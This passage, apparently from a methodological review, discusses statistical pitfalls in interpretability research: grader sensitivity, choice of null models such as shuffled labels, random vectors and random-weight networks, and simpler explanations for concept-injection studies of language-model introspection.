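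Cut-offs need the same care, because they vary even within a study. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) normally excludes answers that score 50 or less out of 100 for coherence, but uses a cut-off of 99 for one set of prompts. It lists its filters in the order the code applies them, so others can rerun the analysis with a different cut-off. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) set its criteria before the analysis and reports the conditions that failed them. One criterion was that fewer than 50% of the steering directions should fall short of a target effect. A condition with 46% met this criterion, but the paper called it borderline and excluded it from the main analysis, so setting the criteria in advance didn't remove all judgment.

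### When the choice of model or prompt flips the conclusion

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, and some have measured how much the results depend on the choice of model and prompt. Their findings apply directly to injection studies, where a model labels every answer.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reanalyzed a trial of a literacy program in which human graders had scored children's essays. The original effect was 0.44. When eight language models scored the same essays, every model found a positive effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Changing the grader therefore changed the estimated size of the effect but not the conclusion that there was one. In a second study, on whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news, two of the eight models reversed even the direction of the result.

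Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, did this on a much larger scale, with 37 labeling tasks, 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels. They call wrong conclusions that result from the choice of configuration "LLM hacking", whether or not anyone intended them. They define risk as the average rate of wrong conclusions over all configurations, which ranged from about 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. Feasibility is the share of hypotheses for which at least one configuration gives a particular wrong conclusion. At least one configuration produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none.

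The second figure is weaker evidence of a fault in the labels than it appears, because eighteen models and five prompts make 90 configurations, and 90 independent tests at the 5% level would yield at least one false finding 99% of the time. The average rate of false findings is better evidence. GPT-4o found a difference in about 26% of the cases where human labels showed none, whereas randomly assigned labels did so in only 8%. Some of these disagreements are trivial, such as a p-value of 0.06 that becomes 0.04, and Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between a significant and a nonsignificant result need not itself be significant. But errors were also common far from the threshold.

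Thomas and her co-authors chose tasks where the truth was known, so they didn't have to rely on human labels. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled none of them as AI-written when it received them one at a time under a plain prompt, and 13 when it received them in batches of ten. The food-diary task is weaker evidence of bias. The study counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, which happened in 44 combinations of model and configuration, about a quarter of those with usable answers. A fair coin would give at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, so a long enough search can produce these results by chance even if the prompts have no effect.

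More recent work is more favorable to the models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three human coders label texts from 14 political science studies. All but one older model agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other, and disagreements fell largely on the same ambiguous texts. Clearer instructions improved agreement among the humans and between humans and models. Good agreement still doesn't guarantee the right conclusion, because the errors may differ between the groups being compared. In the literacy trial, the model whose scores correlated best with the human scores (0.73) gave a smaller effect than a model with a correlation of 0.65.

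Ambiguous grading instructions are a problem in concept injection experiments. Lederman and Mahowald's grading prompt asks for a "VERY lenient" judgment of whether the model named the right concept, and accepts anything in the same "semantic neighborhood", such as weather for lightning. They found the grader sometimes too permissive, and in one experiment counted exact mentions of the word instead. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that rewording instructions can alter labels even when the meaning stays the same. When scores are close, changing the grader can also change which method ranks first. In *ORBIT* (2026), a second grading model reversed the order of the top two steering methods in one of three settings. Researchers who save the model's answers can check whether their results depend on the grading, with little extra work, by grading the answers again with a stricter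 prompt and a different grader.

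## Choosing the null model

After counting the configurations they searched, researchers still have to choose a null model to compare the best result against. Lindsey used trials without an injection, and the model raised no false alarms in them. This rules out the possibility that the model claims to notice injections whether or not there are any. But an injection both adds a concept to the activations and disturbs them, and neither happens in the trials without one, so the comparison can't show which of the two the model responds to.

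An ideal null model would lack the claimed capacity but keep everything else that could produce a high score. Real null models remove something more specific, such as the meaning of the vector or the training of the network. Outscoring one shows only that the removed property affects the score.

### Guessing and shuffled labels

Chance guessing is the simplest null and requires only a known probability, such as 10% when there are ten positions. It assumes that a model without the capacity has no response bias that happens to match the right answers. If a model always answers "position 1" and the researchers happened to place 20% of the injections there, it will score 20%, twice the chance rate, without detecting any of them.

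A permutation test deals with this. The researcher keeps the model's answers, randomly shuffles the true positions among them, and recomputes the score, repeating this thousands of times. The model that always answers "position 1" scores 20% after every shuffle too, so its real score no longer stands out. The test assumes exchangeability, which means that if there were no effect, any label could equally well have gone with any answer.

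Exchangeability fails when neighboring data points resemble each other. For example, temperatures in Paris and Chicago both rise over 100 days of spring, so they might correlate at 0.8 although neither city's weather drives the other's. Shuffling the days of one series destroys its upward trend, and the shuffled correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The real correlation therefore has a Z score of about 8, but the test has detected only that both series change smoothly.

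Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, tested whether patterns inside small neural networks trained to solve equations from physics follow physical quantities, such as the steepness of the solution, over a grid of points in space and time. Against a null made by shuffling the quantities across grid points, every quantity passed with Z above 5. That is unsurprising, because with 4,000 evaluation points, a correlation of only 0.08 between one pattern and one quantity gives a Z of 5. A network with random weights could also have passed, because it too computes smooth functions of space and time. Patil and colleagues therefore used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as their null.

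Suppose a sweep tests each of 50 concepts with ten wordings of the question. The ten answers about one concept, such as trumpets, will tend to resemble each other, so a researcher who shuffles the labels should move all ten together. Otherwise the test treats the 500 answers as independent.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. High accuracy may mean that the activations represent the property, or only that the probe learned the task from its own training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) separates the two with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever the word occurs. Such tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing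 which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The choice of null also affected which layer looked best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

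Later papers disputed the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task always gives a word such as "love" the same tag, even though the word can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorization and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other results pointed the opposite way. It traces the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot contain the information needed to predict random tags. Activations can contain that information, because knowing which word is present is enough to predict its tag.

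A more careful control shuffles labels only among cases that are alike in other respects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to tell which activations from a chain of reasoning help a model recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting their position. To rule this out, the paper shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis still beat this control, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 in the two models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers who inject concepts could shuffle concept names only among equally common words, to check that the model does more than name common ones.

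### Wrong concepts and random vectors

Suppose a model answers "ocean" whenever it reports a thought, and a lenient grader accepts "ocean" for 5 of the 50 concepts, including waves and ships. If the model reports a thought on every trial, it will be credited with identifying 10% of the concepts. Scoring each answer against a concept from another trial also gives 10%, which shows that the score doesn't depend on which concept was injected. This null requires new grading but no new runs of the model. Favorite words and lenient grading alone can't explain a score above this null, but the model may still be naming the concept only because the injection made that word more likely to appear.

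Researchers can also mislead the model about what was injected. *Steering Awareness* (2025) injects one concept while the prompt names another, and counts the model as correct if it names the injected concept and rejects the suggestion. The model therefore can't succeed by copying the answer from the prompt. In a separate experiment on whether models can deliberately control their internal states, Lindsey computed vectors for a list of control words in the usual way and plotted the results as a band for comparison.

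Random vectors of matched length test whether the size of a disturbance is enough to produce the effect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) replaced each concept vector with random noise of the same length, over 16 prompting conditions, nine concepts and ten random seeds. The noise raised the probability of a "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concept vectors. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, models had to say where in a text an injection had occurred. With random directions, Qwen3-4B was right 0.84% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B was right 6.71% of the time, and Gemma-3-12B was never right. The models also reported an injection no more often than when there was none.

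Both papers conclude that the models respond specifically to concepts. This claim goes further than their results, which rule out the vector's length as the whole explanation. In a space of 5,376 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction (the cosine similarity is nearly always below 0.05), whereas a model's real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Later layers may therefore respond weakly to a random vector because it is unlike anything they normally receive. A stricter null would use random vectors that vary in the same way as real activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew some of their random directions this way in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, estimating the variation from the activations for 100,000 tokens. Another option is to subtract the activations for one text from those for an unrelated text,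 which produces a realistic vector that represents no particular concept.

The search in *A mechanistic study* also put random vectors at a disadvantage, because the paper used the layer and strength that worked best for concept vectors. Random vectors might do better at other settings. Researchers also cannot assume that random directions do nothing in a new model. In *Angular Steering* (2025), which steers by rotating activations within a plane, fully random planes had little or no effect in five of six models but a larger effect in the sixth.

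Whether a model is wrong to say "yes" to injected random noise depends on the claim. *Steering Awareness* treats this answer as a mistake because noise has no meaning to report. If the claim is only that a model can detect that something was added to its activations, "yes" is the right answer, so noise tests the capacity and cannot serve as its null. A null for this claim must instead rule out that the injection simply pushes the model towards "yes", for example with control questions like those in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025).

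### Networks with random weights

If a method finds the same thing in a trained network and in one that has learned nothing, the finding cannot be evidence of learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this reasoning to saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). These maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier. They replaced a network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the top layer down or in one layer at a time, and also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed when the weights did, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

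*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated the exercise on a version of BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights. The paper ran the model on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance on sentences it wasn't trained on. Random layers transform their input but don't erase the differences between words, so a sentence with "terrible" still produces different activations from one with "wonderful".

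Correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove the probe's result on the random BERT. The probe would succeed again on new reviews, because the activations do carry information about sentiment. The mistake is to infer that the network learned to represent it. The salmon's active voxels, by contrast, were noise, and a second scan would probably have shown them in other places or not at all. *Dead Salmons* argues that correction solved the problem with the salmon scan but that interpretability has a deeper one, because several incompatible explanations often fit the same activations equally well.

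The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher sets either unit to 0, the other still produces the correct output. "The network works through A" and "the network works through B" therefore both pass this test perfectly, however many trials the researcher runs. But when the input is 0, setting either unit to 1 changes the output, so only an explanation that includes both units fits.

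The paper also turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. A researcher applies the whole method to B randomized copies of the network, counts the number k that score at least as high as the real one, and calculates

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the real network among the possible draws, which keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of copies B. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048; with 100 copies, it is about 0.0099. The test assumes that if training had contributed nothing, the real network would be just another draw from the randomized family. A small p-value shows that the network differs from that family, but not which effect of training caused the difference.

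With 100 random copies each, *Dead Salmons* ran the test on three kinds of probe:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the random copies of Pythia-160M kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that a model looks up for each token before the first layer). The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers lowered this to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model beat that baseline clearly, with a Z of about 25. Compared with guessing, even the bare embeddings had a Z of about 100.

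The sentiment result leaves open whether BERT's layers add anything. Their advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, and it may have missed significance because the test had limited power. The paper makes a related point about parts of speech, which the other layers do represent, but no better than random layers that inherit the information from the words.

A sound method can also fail a comparison with random weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map of a trained network may highlight the same thing as a map of a random one. They built images with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks. Yona and Greenfeld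 agree that a map that ignores the network is useless for explaining it, but they warn that even a carefully run test may be too easy to pass, since both methods they tried passed it.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one understandable concept. To test this, they often have a language model describe what activates a direction, then check whether the description predicts when the direction is active.

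Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of them. In the largest model, the interpretability scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped, although the gap was wider in small models. To check the scoring, they replaced a trained model's word embeddings with noise, so that the same word had a different vector each time, and scores fell to near chance. Apparently a consistent vector for each word is enough to produce a good score, even if the layers above have learned nothing.

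One measure, the range of words a direction responds to, did separate the networks. In trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in randomized models they stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores miss how abstract a direction is, and they explicitly do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. Their results also show that it matters how the weights are randomized. Networks whose random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights resembled the trained network more closely than did networks with the actual weights from before training.

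Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder and left the language model intact, so their comparison tests the method but not what the language model learned. Autoencoders with partly random components came close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting concepts from single directions (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing a model's factual answers (0.73 against 0.72). They attribute the result on single directions partly to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of directions, some will match a concept by luck, and a random dictionary of the same size has as many chances to match.

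However, the versions that did best were not very random. Training could move each direction as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. This allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the start, which leaves a lot of room to learn in thousands of dimensions. When the directions stayed completely fixed, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. The random baselines show that good scores do not require fully learned directions, but the comparison with fixed directions suggests that learning still helps. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of the scores, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

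### Networks trained on something else

For concept injection, a network with random weights is useless as a null model because it can't answer questions. Its detection rate would be zero at every layer and strength, so any model that can converse would beat it. The null model must be able to converse and lack only what the claim is about. To test whether a model's final training stage produced its introspection, for example, researchers could compare the model with its version from before that stage, provided the earlier version can follow the prompt. Randomizing only some of the weights, such as those in one block of layers, may also leave enough language ability for a comparison.

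Patil and colleagues built such a null for each equation from 5 untrained networks and 15 trained on other equations, then tested whether the real network exceeded the 95th percentile of these 20. Of 25 physical quantities, 13 passed with the best single direction from a sparse autoencoder, and 16 passed with a probe of the whole layer. If training on the right equation made no difference, we would expect only one or two to pass. The clearest evidence came from the terms of the equations. In a network trained on an equation for shock waves, a probe recovered 66% of the variation in one such term, compared with a threshold of 7% from the null networks.

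A network could learn something and still fail to beat these nulls. The network for the heat equation solved it with an error of 0.1%, but its solution was so smooth that probes recovered it almost perfectly from every other network too. Patil and colleagues accounted for this in a preregistered test on new equations, where they correctly predicted that the size of the solution, which any network represents, would not beat the null by their margin.

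Beating the null also does not always support the intended interpretation. One network failed to solve its equation, yet its best autoencoder directions beat the null on all four quantities. One of these directions seemed to track the position of a moving wave, but the correlation vanished after Patil and colleagues removed the effect of time, so the direction was tracking time. The null set is also effectively smaller than it looks, because the 15 trained networks come from only five equations, with three random seeds each. In addition, the 95th percentile of 20 values depends on the highest one or two.

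### The objection that random weights are a low bar

*Dead Salmons* concedes that beating a network that has learned nothing is a trivial achievement, and calls removing the artifacts found in such a network "a very low bar". But its formal test also accepts other nulls, such as partly trained networks, networks with one random block, or randomly rotated activations. Different nulls test different hypotheses, so researchers should report which one they used and why. Several need no retraining and no more compute than a single pass through the model, so compute is a poor reason to omit them.

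A weak null model is still useful when widely used scores fail to beat it, as Heap and colleagues found, but beating it does not prove the more interesting claim. The following table pairs common claims with nulls that test them. When a claim rests on the best configuration in a sweep, the null needs to go through the same search as the real experiment.

| Claim | Null model to beat | Explanation still open |
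|---|---|---|
| Answers depend on whether there was an injection | Shuffled labels, moved in blocks where trials are related | The injection pushes the model towards "yes" |
| The model names the injected concept | Answers scored against concepts from other trials | The injection makes the word likelier to appear |
| The model responds to a concept, beyond the size of the disturbance | Random vectors of matched length, preferably varying like real activations | Any realistic direction has the same effect |
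| A probe reads a property that the activations represent | Control task with random labels | The model never uses the property |
| Training the layers created a representation | Random layers with the trained embeddings kept | Training on almost any text would have done the same |
| A particular kind of training created a capacity | The model before that training, or models trained on something else | Some other difference between the models |

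## Ruling out simpler explanations of the same answers

In Lederman and Mahowald's sweep, Qwen reported an injection in more than half of its coherent answers at layer 30, but in none of the 30 trials without one. A significance test can rule out luck as the cause of this difference, but it can't show why the injection changed the answers, which is what the claim is about. The injection might push the model towards "yes" on any question, or only under this kind of prompt, or the model might react to it as it would to anything odd. More trials can't rule out these explanations, because each would also produce a high rate. Researchers need conditions in which the explanations predict different results.

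### A general push towards "yes"

Lindsey tested whether steering vectors make "yes" more likely for any question by injecting them while asking Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". The rate of "yes" answers did not rise. Lederman and Mahowald repeated this with 20 questions and the ten concepts that each model detected best, collecting 750 answers per question across layers and strengths. Without an injection, Qwen answered "no" to 18 of the questions. Injections often changed its answer on only one of these, which asked whether it has a special interest in fruits (22.7% "yes"). For Llama, the only answer that often changed was on whether snakes have eyelids (11.2%).

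However, counting answers can miss a general shift toward "yes". Before a model picks a token, it gives each candidate a score called a logit, and the odds of "yes" against "no" depend on the difference between their logits. Suppose an injection raises this difference by 3 for every question. If the difference starts at −2 for the question about injected thoughts, the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 73%. If it starts at −10 for "Can humans breathe underwater?", the probability rises only from 0.005% to 0.09%, and a researcher who counts answers will see no change.

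Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, therefore measured the logits. They tested eight layers and five strengths on Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, and compared the shift towards "yes" on a question about an injected thought with the shift on plainly false questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across the 40 configurations, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by an average of −0.006 ± 0.033 logits. In this model, the shift on the question about an injected thought reflected only a general push towards "yes".

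The evidence for a general push is that the two shifts were the same size. Their correlation alone would not show this, because two shifts can correlate perfectly even if one is a hundred times larger. However, an appendix to the paper reports the same two numbers for a different sweep of 12 configurations, attributes the −0.006 to the false question alone, and concludes that there is no general push. The main text's plot supports the main text's reading, because the points lie on the line of equality. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a similar finding by Victor Godet in another model, Mistral-22B.

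In larger models, however, there is evidence that injections don't push the answer to every question the same way. Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens, which converts the activations at a middle layer into the answer they would produce if the model stopped there. On ordinary questions, injections mostly lowered the odds of "yes" or left them unchanged. On the question about injected thoughts, they raised the odds of "yes" at middle layers, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even in trials where the model finally answered "no".

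Lindsey also injected random vectors. These produced no detections until he made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength in his headline result. At that length, they produced 9 detections in 100 trials. This is significantly more than the zero false alarms in 100 trials without an injection (p ≈ 0.003), so a vector doesn't need to represent a concept to produce a "yes". But random vectors are clearly less effective than concept vectors, which succeed about 20% of the time at strength 2 even though the model must also name the concept.

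Concept vectors may work better because many happen to point in a direction that favors "yes". If so, reversing a vector should push the model towards "no". Lindsey found that reversed vectors at strength 4 worked about as well as the originals, although the words the model then named, such as "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested the idea on Gemma3-27B by subtracting one concept's vector from another's and injecting the difference in both directions. If a single direction favored "yes", at most one of the two injections would work. For pairs of concepts that the model detects well, both directions produced detections in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 3.2% for pairs that it detects poorly.

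The paper also found the direction that best separated the average vectors of well-detected and poorly detected concepts, and swapped components along it between the two groups. Giving well-detected concepts the component of a poorly detected one lowered their detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping that component and swapping everything else lowered the rate to 44.4%. This single direction therefore explains only part of the effect.

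Another solution is to ask a question that can't be answered with "yes". In a task that Hahami and colleagues took from Godet, the model reads ten sentences and must identify the one that has a vector added to its tokens. The researchers move the injection through all ten positions, so a preference for a particular number can't raise the score above 10%. In their strength-comparison task, the model reads two sentences with injections of different strengths and picks the stronger, and they then swap the strengths. Llama-3.1-8B had shown only a general push on the yes-or-no question, but it reached 100% on both of these tasks at its best setting, so it does carry usable information about injections.

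Llama scored only 16.8% at locating the injection and 44.1% at comparing strengths, averaged over all settings. Because of the swap, a model that ignored the injections would score 50% on the comparison, which suggests that at some settings Llama picked the sentence with the weaker injection more often. These tasks also do not rule out that the model picks the disturbed sentence merely because it stands out, as a sentence in another language would.

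### A push that depends on the prompt

The usual prompt suggests that a researcher may have done something strange to the model. An injection might make the model more willing to accept such a suggestion, and questions about snakes can't test this because they contain no such suggestion. Lederman and Mahowald kept the format but changed the suggestion. One version of the prompt suggested that the researcher can give the model hands that it can feel, and another that Donald Trump may be injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. With injections at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen claimed to have hands 29% of the time and answered "yes" about the cow in 16.3% of coherent answers.

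The detection rates for injected thoughts in the same region were higher, at 30% to 60%. But the hands result suggests that the prompt's format could account for a large part of these detections, all of which would seem to require introspection if compared only with trials without an injection. Lederman and Mahowald point out that the model agrees more readily that it has received an injection, which a researcher can perform, than that it has hands, and they consider this consistent with access to its internal states. The same pattern would appear if an injected model accepted plausible suggestions more often than absurd ones. A better control would be to suggest something equally plausible that the researcher had not done.

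Lederman and Mahowald also showed Qwen a transcript of the experiment with another model and asked whether that model had received an injection. Qwen had no evidence about this, yet when it received injections itself, it said "yes" about the other model about as often as about its own thoughts at many layers. The rate for its own thoughts was noticeably higher only at layers 20 to 35 and strengths 5 and 6, and they focused their later controls and timing experiment on that region.

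In an earlier version of the paper, they interpreted this gap as evidence of "direct access", meaning that the model was consulting its own state rather than inferring an answer that would apply equally to another model. But the transcript had also made the prompt much longer. When they wrote long prompts in which the transcript showed Qwen itself, detection at the early layers fell to about the same level as for the other model, so length had caused much of the gap. With a short prompt about another model, the rate of "yes" answers was much higher than with the transcript, though often still significantly below the rate for Qwen's own thoughts. They say this remaining gap supports direct access, but the sensitivity to wording has made them less confident.

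Neither result came from too few trials. The gap was real in both versions of the paper, but its interpretation changed because the two prompts differed in more than one way. This problem doesn't affect the comparison with hands and the cow, because those prompts are also short.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested seven versions of the prompt on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. One rival explanation is that the injection makes the model more likely to mention the concept, and claiming to detect it gives the model a reason to do so. To test this, one prompt let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and another penalized naming a concept at all. Both models still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms. Lindsey had tried the first kind of prompt on Opus 4.1 and got 18% in 50 trials, about the same as with his original prompt.

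Some of the seven versions did worse. Describing an injection as a word "on the tip of your tongue", or not mentioning injections at all, produced more false alarms and fewer detections. Requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. The paper's claim of robustness therefore applies only to rewordings of a question about injected thoughts. Injected models may still agree with other suggestions, as Qwen did.

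The false-alarm rate of zero also depends on details of the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* finds that it holds for trial numbers 1 to 10, but that some other numbers make Gemma report injections that never happened. For example, "Trial 30" reliably produces a report of apples.

### Noticing something without knowing what

"Apple" was also the most common wrong guess in Lederman and Mahowald's data, for both Qwen and Llama. It made up 74.8% of the 4,733 cases in which Qwen reported a detection and named a specific wrong concept, and 21.3% of Llama's wrong guesses. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when simply asked to "Name a word". Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the model detects that something is unusual without reliable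 access to what it is, and then gives a stock answer.

The wrong guesses alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The lenient grader counted related words as correct, so the guesses it marked wrong were by definition unrelated to the injected concept. If the model had access to the content on some trials, most of those trials would be among the correct answers, which this analysis leaves out.

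Three further experiments don't have this weakness:

- In the usual set-up, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." When the researchers replaced this with the name of the concept, correct identification on Qwen rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. On both models, identification gained more than detection at every layer.
- When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection on Qwen barely changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often at layers 50 to 90.
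- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answer. Correct ones appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and after about 43 for injections at layer 35.

These results suggest that the model often names the right word because the continuing injection makes that word more likely. Lindsey's success rate may therefore reflect both a judgment about the model's state and an ordinary effect of steering. Lindsey requires the report to come before the word, but the model could still say "yes" for one reason and name the word for another.

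Results from one of Lindsey's own prompts fit this account. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, injecting a concept raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42% over 50 trials, but only two answers suggested awareness of the concept.

### A reaction to anything unusual

Even if a model does detect something, and is not just being pushed towards "yes", it may detect only that something is odd. In the standard experiment, such a model would score just as well as one that detects a change to its activations, because every trial with an injection is unusual and every other trial is normal. To separate these possibilities, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt is odd and the activations are left alone. In these "gaslight" trials, the prompt opens with a series of statements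 that the model is obsessed with a certain concept and must bring it up in every response.

When the only permitted answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also reported injections on gaslight trials. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on 48.5% of gaslight trials, 10.9% of trials with a real injection, and none of the ordinary trials.

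A defender of the original claim could reply that neither answer describes a gaslight trial well. The researcher has put a concept into the model's mind, in a sense, and "injection" is the nearest option. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version with a third answer, for an altered prompt. Llama-3.1-70B gave these answers under one of the two wordings they tried:

| What the researchers did | Model answers "nothing" | Model answers "injection" | Model answers "altered prompt" |
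|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Altered the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model attributed real injections to the two causes about equally often. The model did distinguish the conditions to some extent, since it answered "injection" more than twice as often when there was one. Part of that difference arose because it detected injections more often than altered prompts. In only the trials where it reported either cause, it answered "injection" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% after an altered prompt. Under the other wording, it performed near chance.

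The table also shows that in 55% of gaslight trials, the model answered that nothing had happened, even though the text telling it to be obsessed was in its prompt. A model that misses text in its prompt may not have understood the task, so its failure is weak evidence about what it can detect internally.

The choice of layer may matter as well. In the main results, the best of 50 settings for Llama-3.1-70B was at layer 2 of 80, where adding a vector is similar to changing the words. The search included later layers and would have selected one if it had given better accuracy. On Gemma, however, the injections seem to have been much less effective than in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, where the model detected 38.2% of them on average, so the comparison with gaslight trials may be unfair to Gemma.

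Singh and colleagues found a related problem in tests that don't use injection. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, the model sees example sentences labeled according to its own activations and must label new ones. A simple classifier that saw only the word embeddings did as well as the model or better, so success on this test doesn't require access to the activations. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on an arbitrary direction unrelated to meaning, the model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would get by always giving the most common label.

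### Evidence from inside the model

If detection has its own mechanism, researchers may be able to find it and switch it off. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* looked for one in Gemma3-27B using transcoders, small networks that rewrite the computation in part of a layer as a large set of separate features. It found about 200 "gate" features that push the model towards answering "No". The leading gate is most active without an injection and becomes inactive as the injection grows stronger in either direction. Earlier features, which the paper calls "evidence carriers", respond to injections along many different directions and suppress the gates.

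Removing the gates' response to the injection lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting the gates to their activity during an injection, without injecting anything, produced detections up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had no such effect. According to the paper, the model says "yes" because the injection switches off a default "no", which is hard to reconcile with a simple push towards "yes".

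This is better evidence than another success rate because it concerns the steps between the injection and the answer, but it does not rule out two of the rival explanations. Many gate features are active around negative answers to questions in general, so suppressing them might also make the model agree that it has hands. A circuit that responds to disturbances in many directions is also what we would expect if the model reacts to anything unusual, and the paper calls the mechanism "anomaly detection". Recording the gates while the model reads Singh and colleagues' gaslight text would show whether an odd prompt suppresses them too.

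### Removing the injection before asking

*Latent Introspection* changed the timing of the injection. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a fixed first exchange, then removed the vector before asking about the injection. The injection could still affect the answer through the cache, where the model stores intermediate results for each token and reuses them later. The model could not be reacting to an ongoing injection, and it could not infer the concept from its own earlier words, because the researchers had written them.

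When the prompt gave only a plain description of the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The probability hardly changed for control questions with obvious answers, but it shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points for questions that people often get wrong, such as the one about snakes' eyelids. In several conditions, these questions shifted more than the question about injection. This fits the arithmetic of logits, since the same change in logits shifts the probability more when the model is unsure of the answer. Controls should therefore include questions whose starting probability of "yes" is close to that of the question about injection.

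Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, was 70% when the prompt with this document described the intervention correctly and 84% when the prompt falsely said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights. The paper infers that the model can't identify exactly what the intervention was, which agrees with Singh and colleagues. The document's effect also varied between models. On Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

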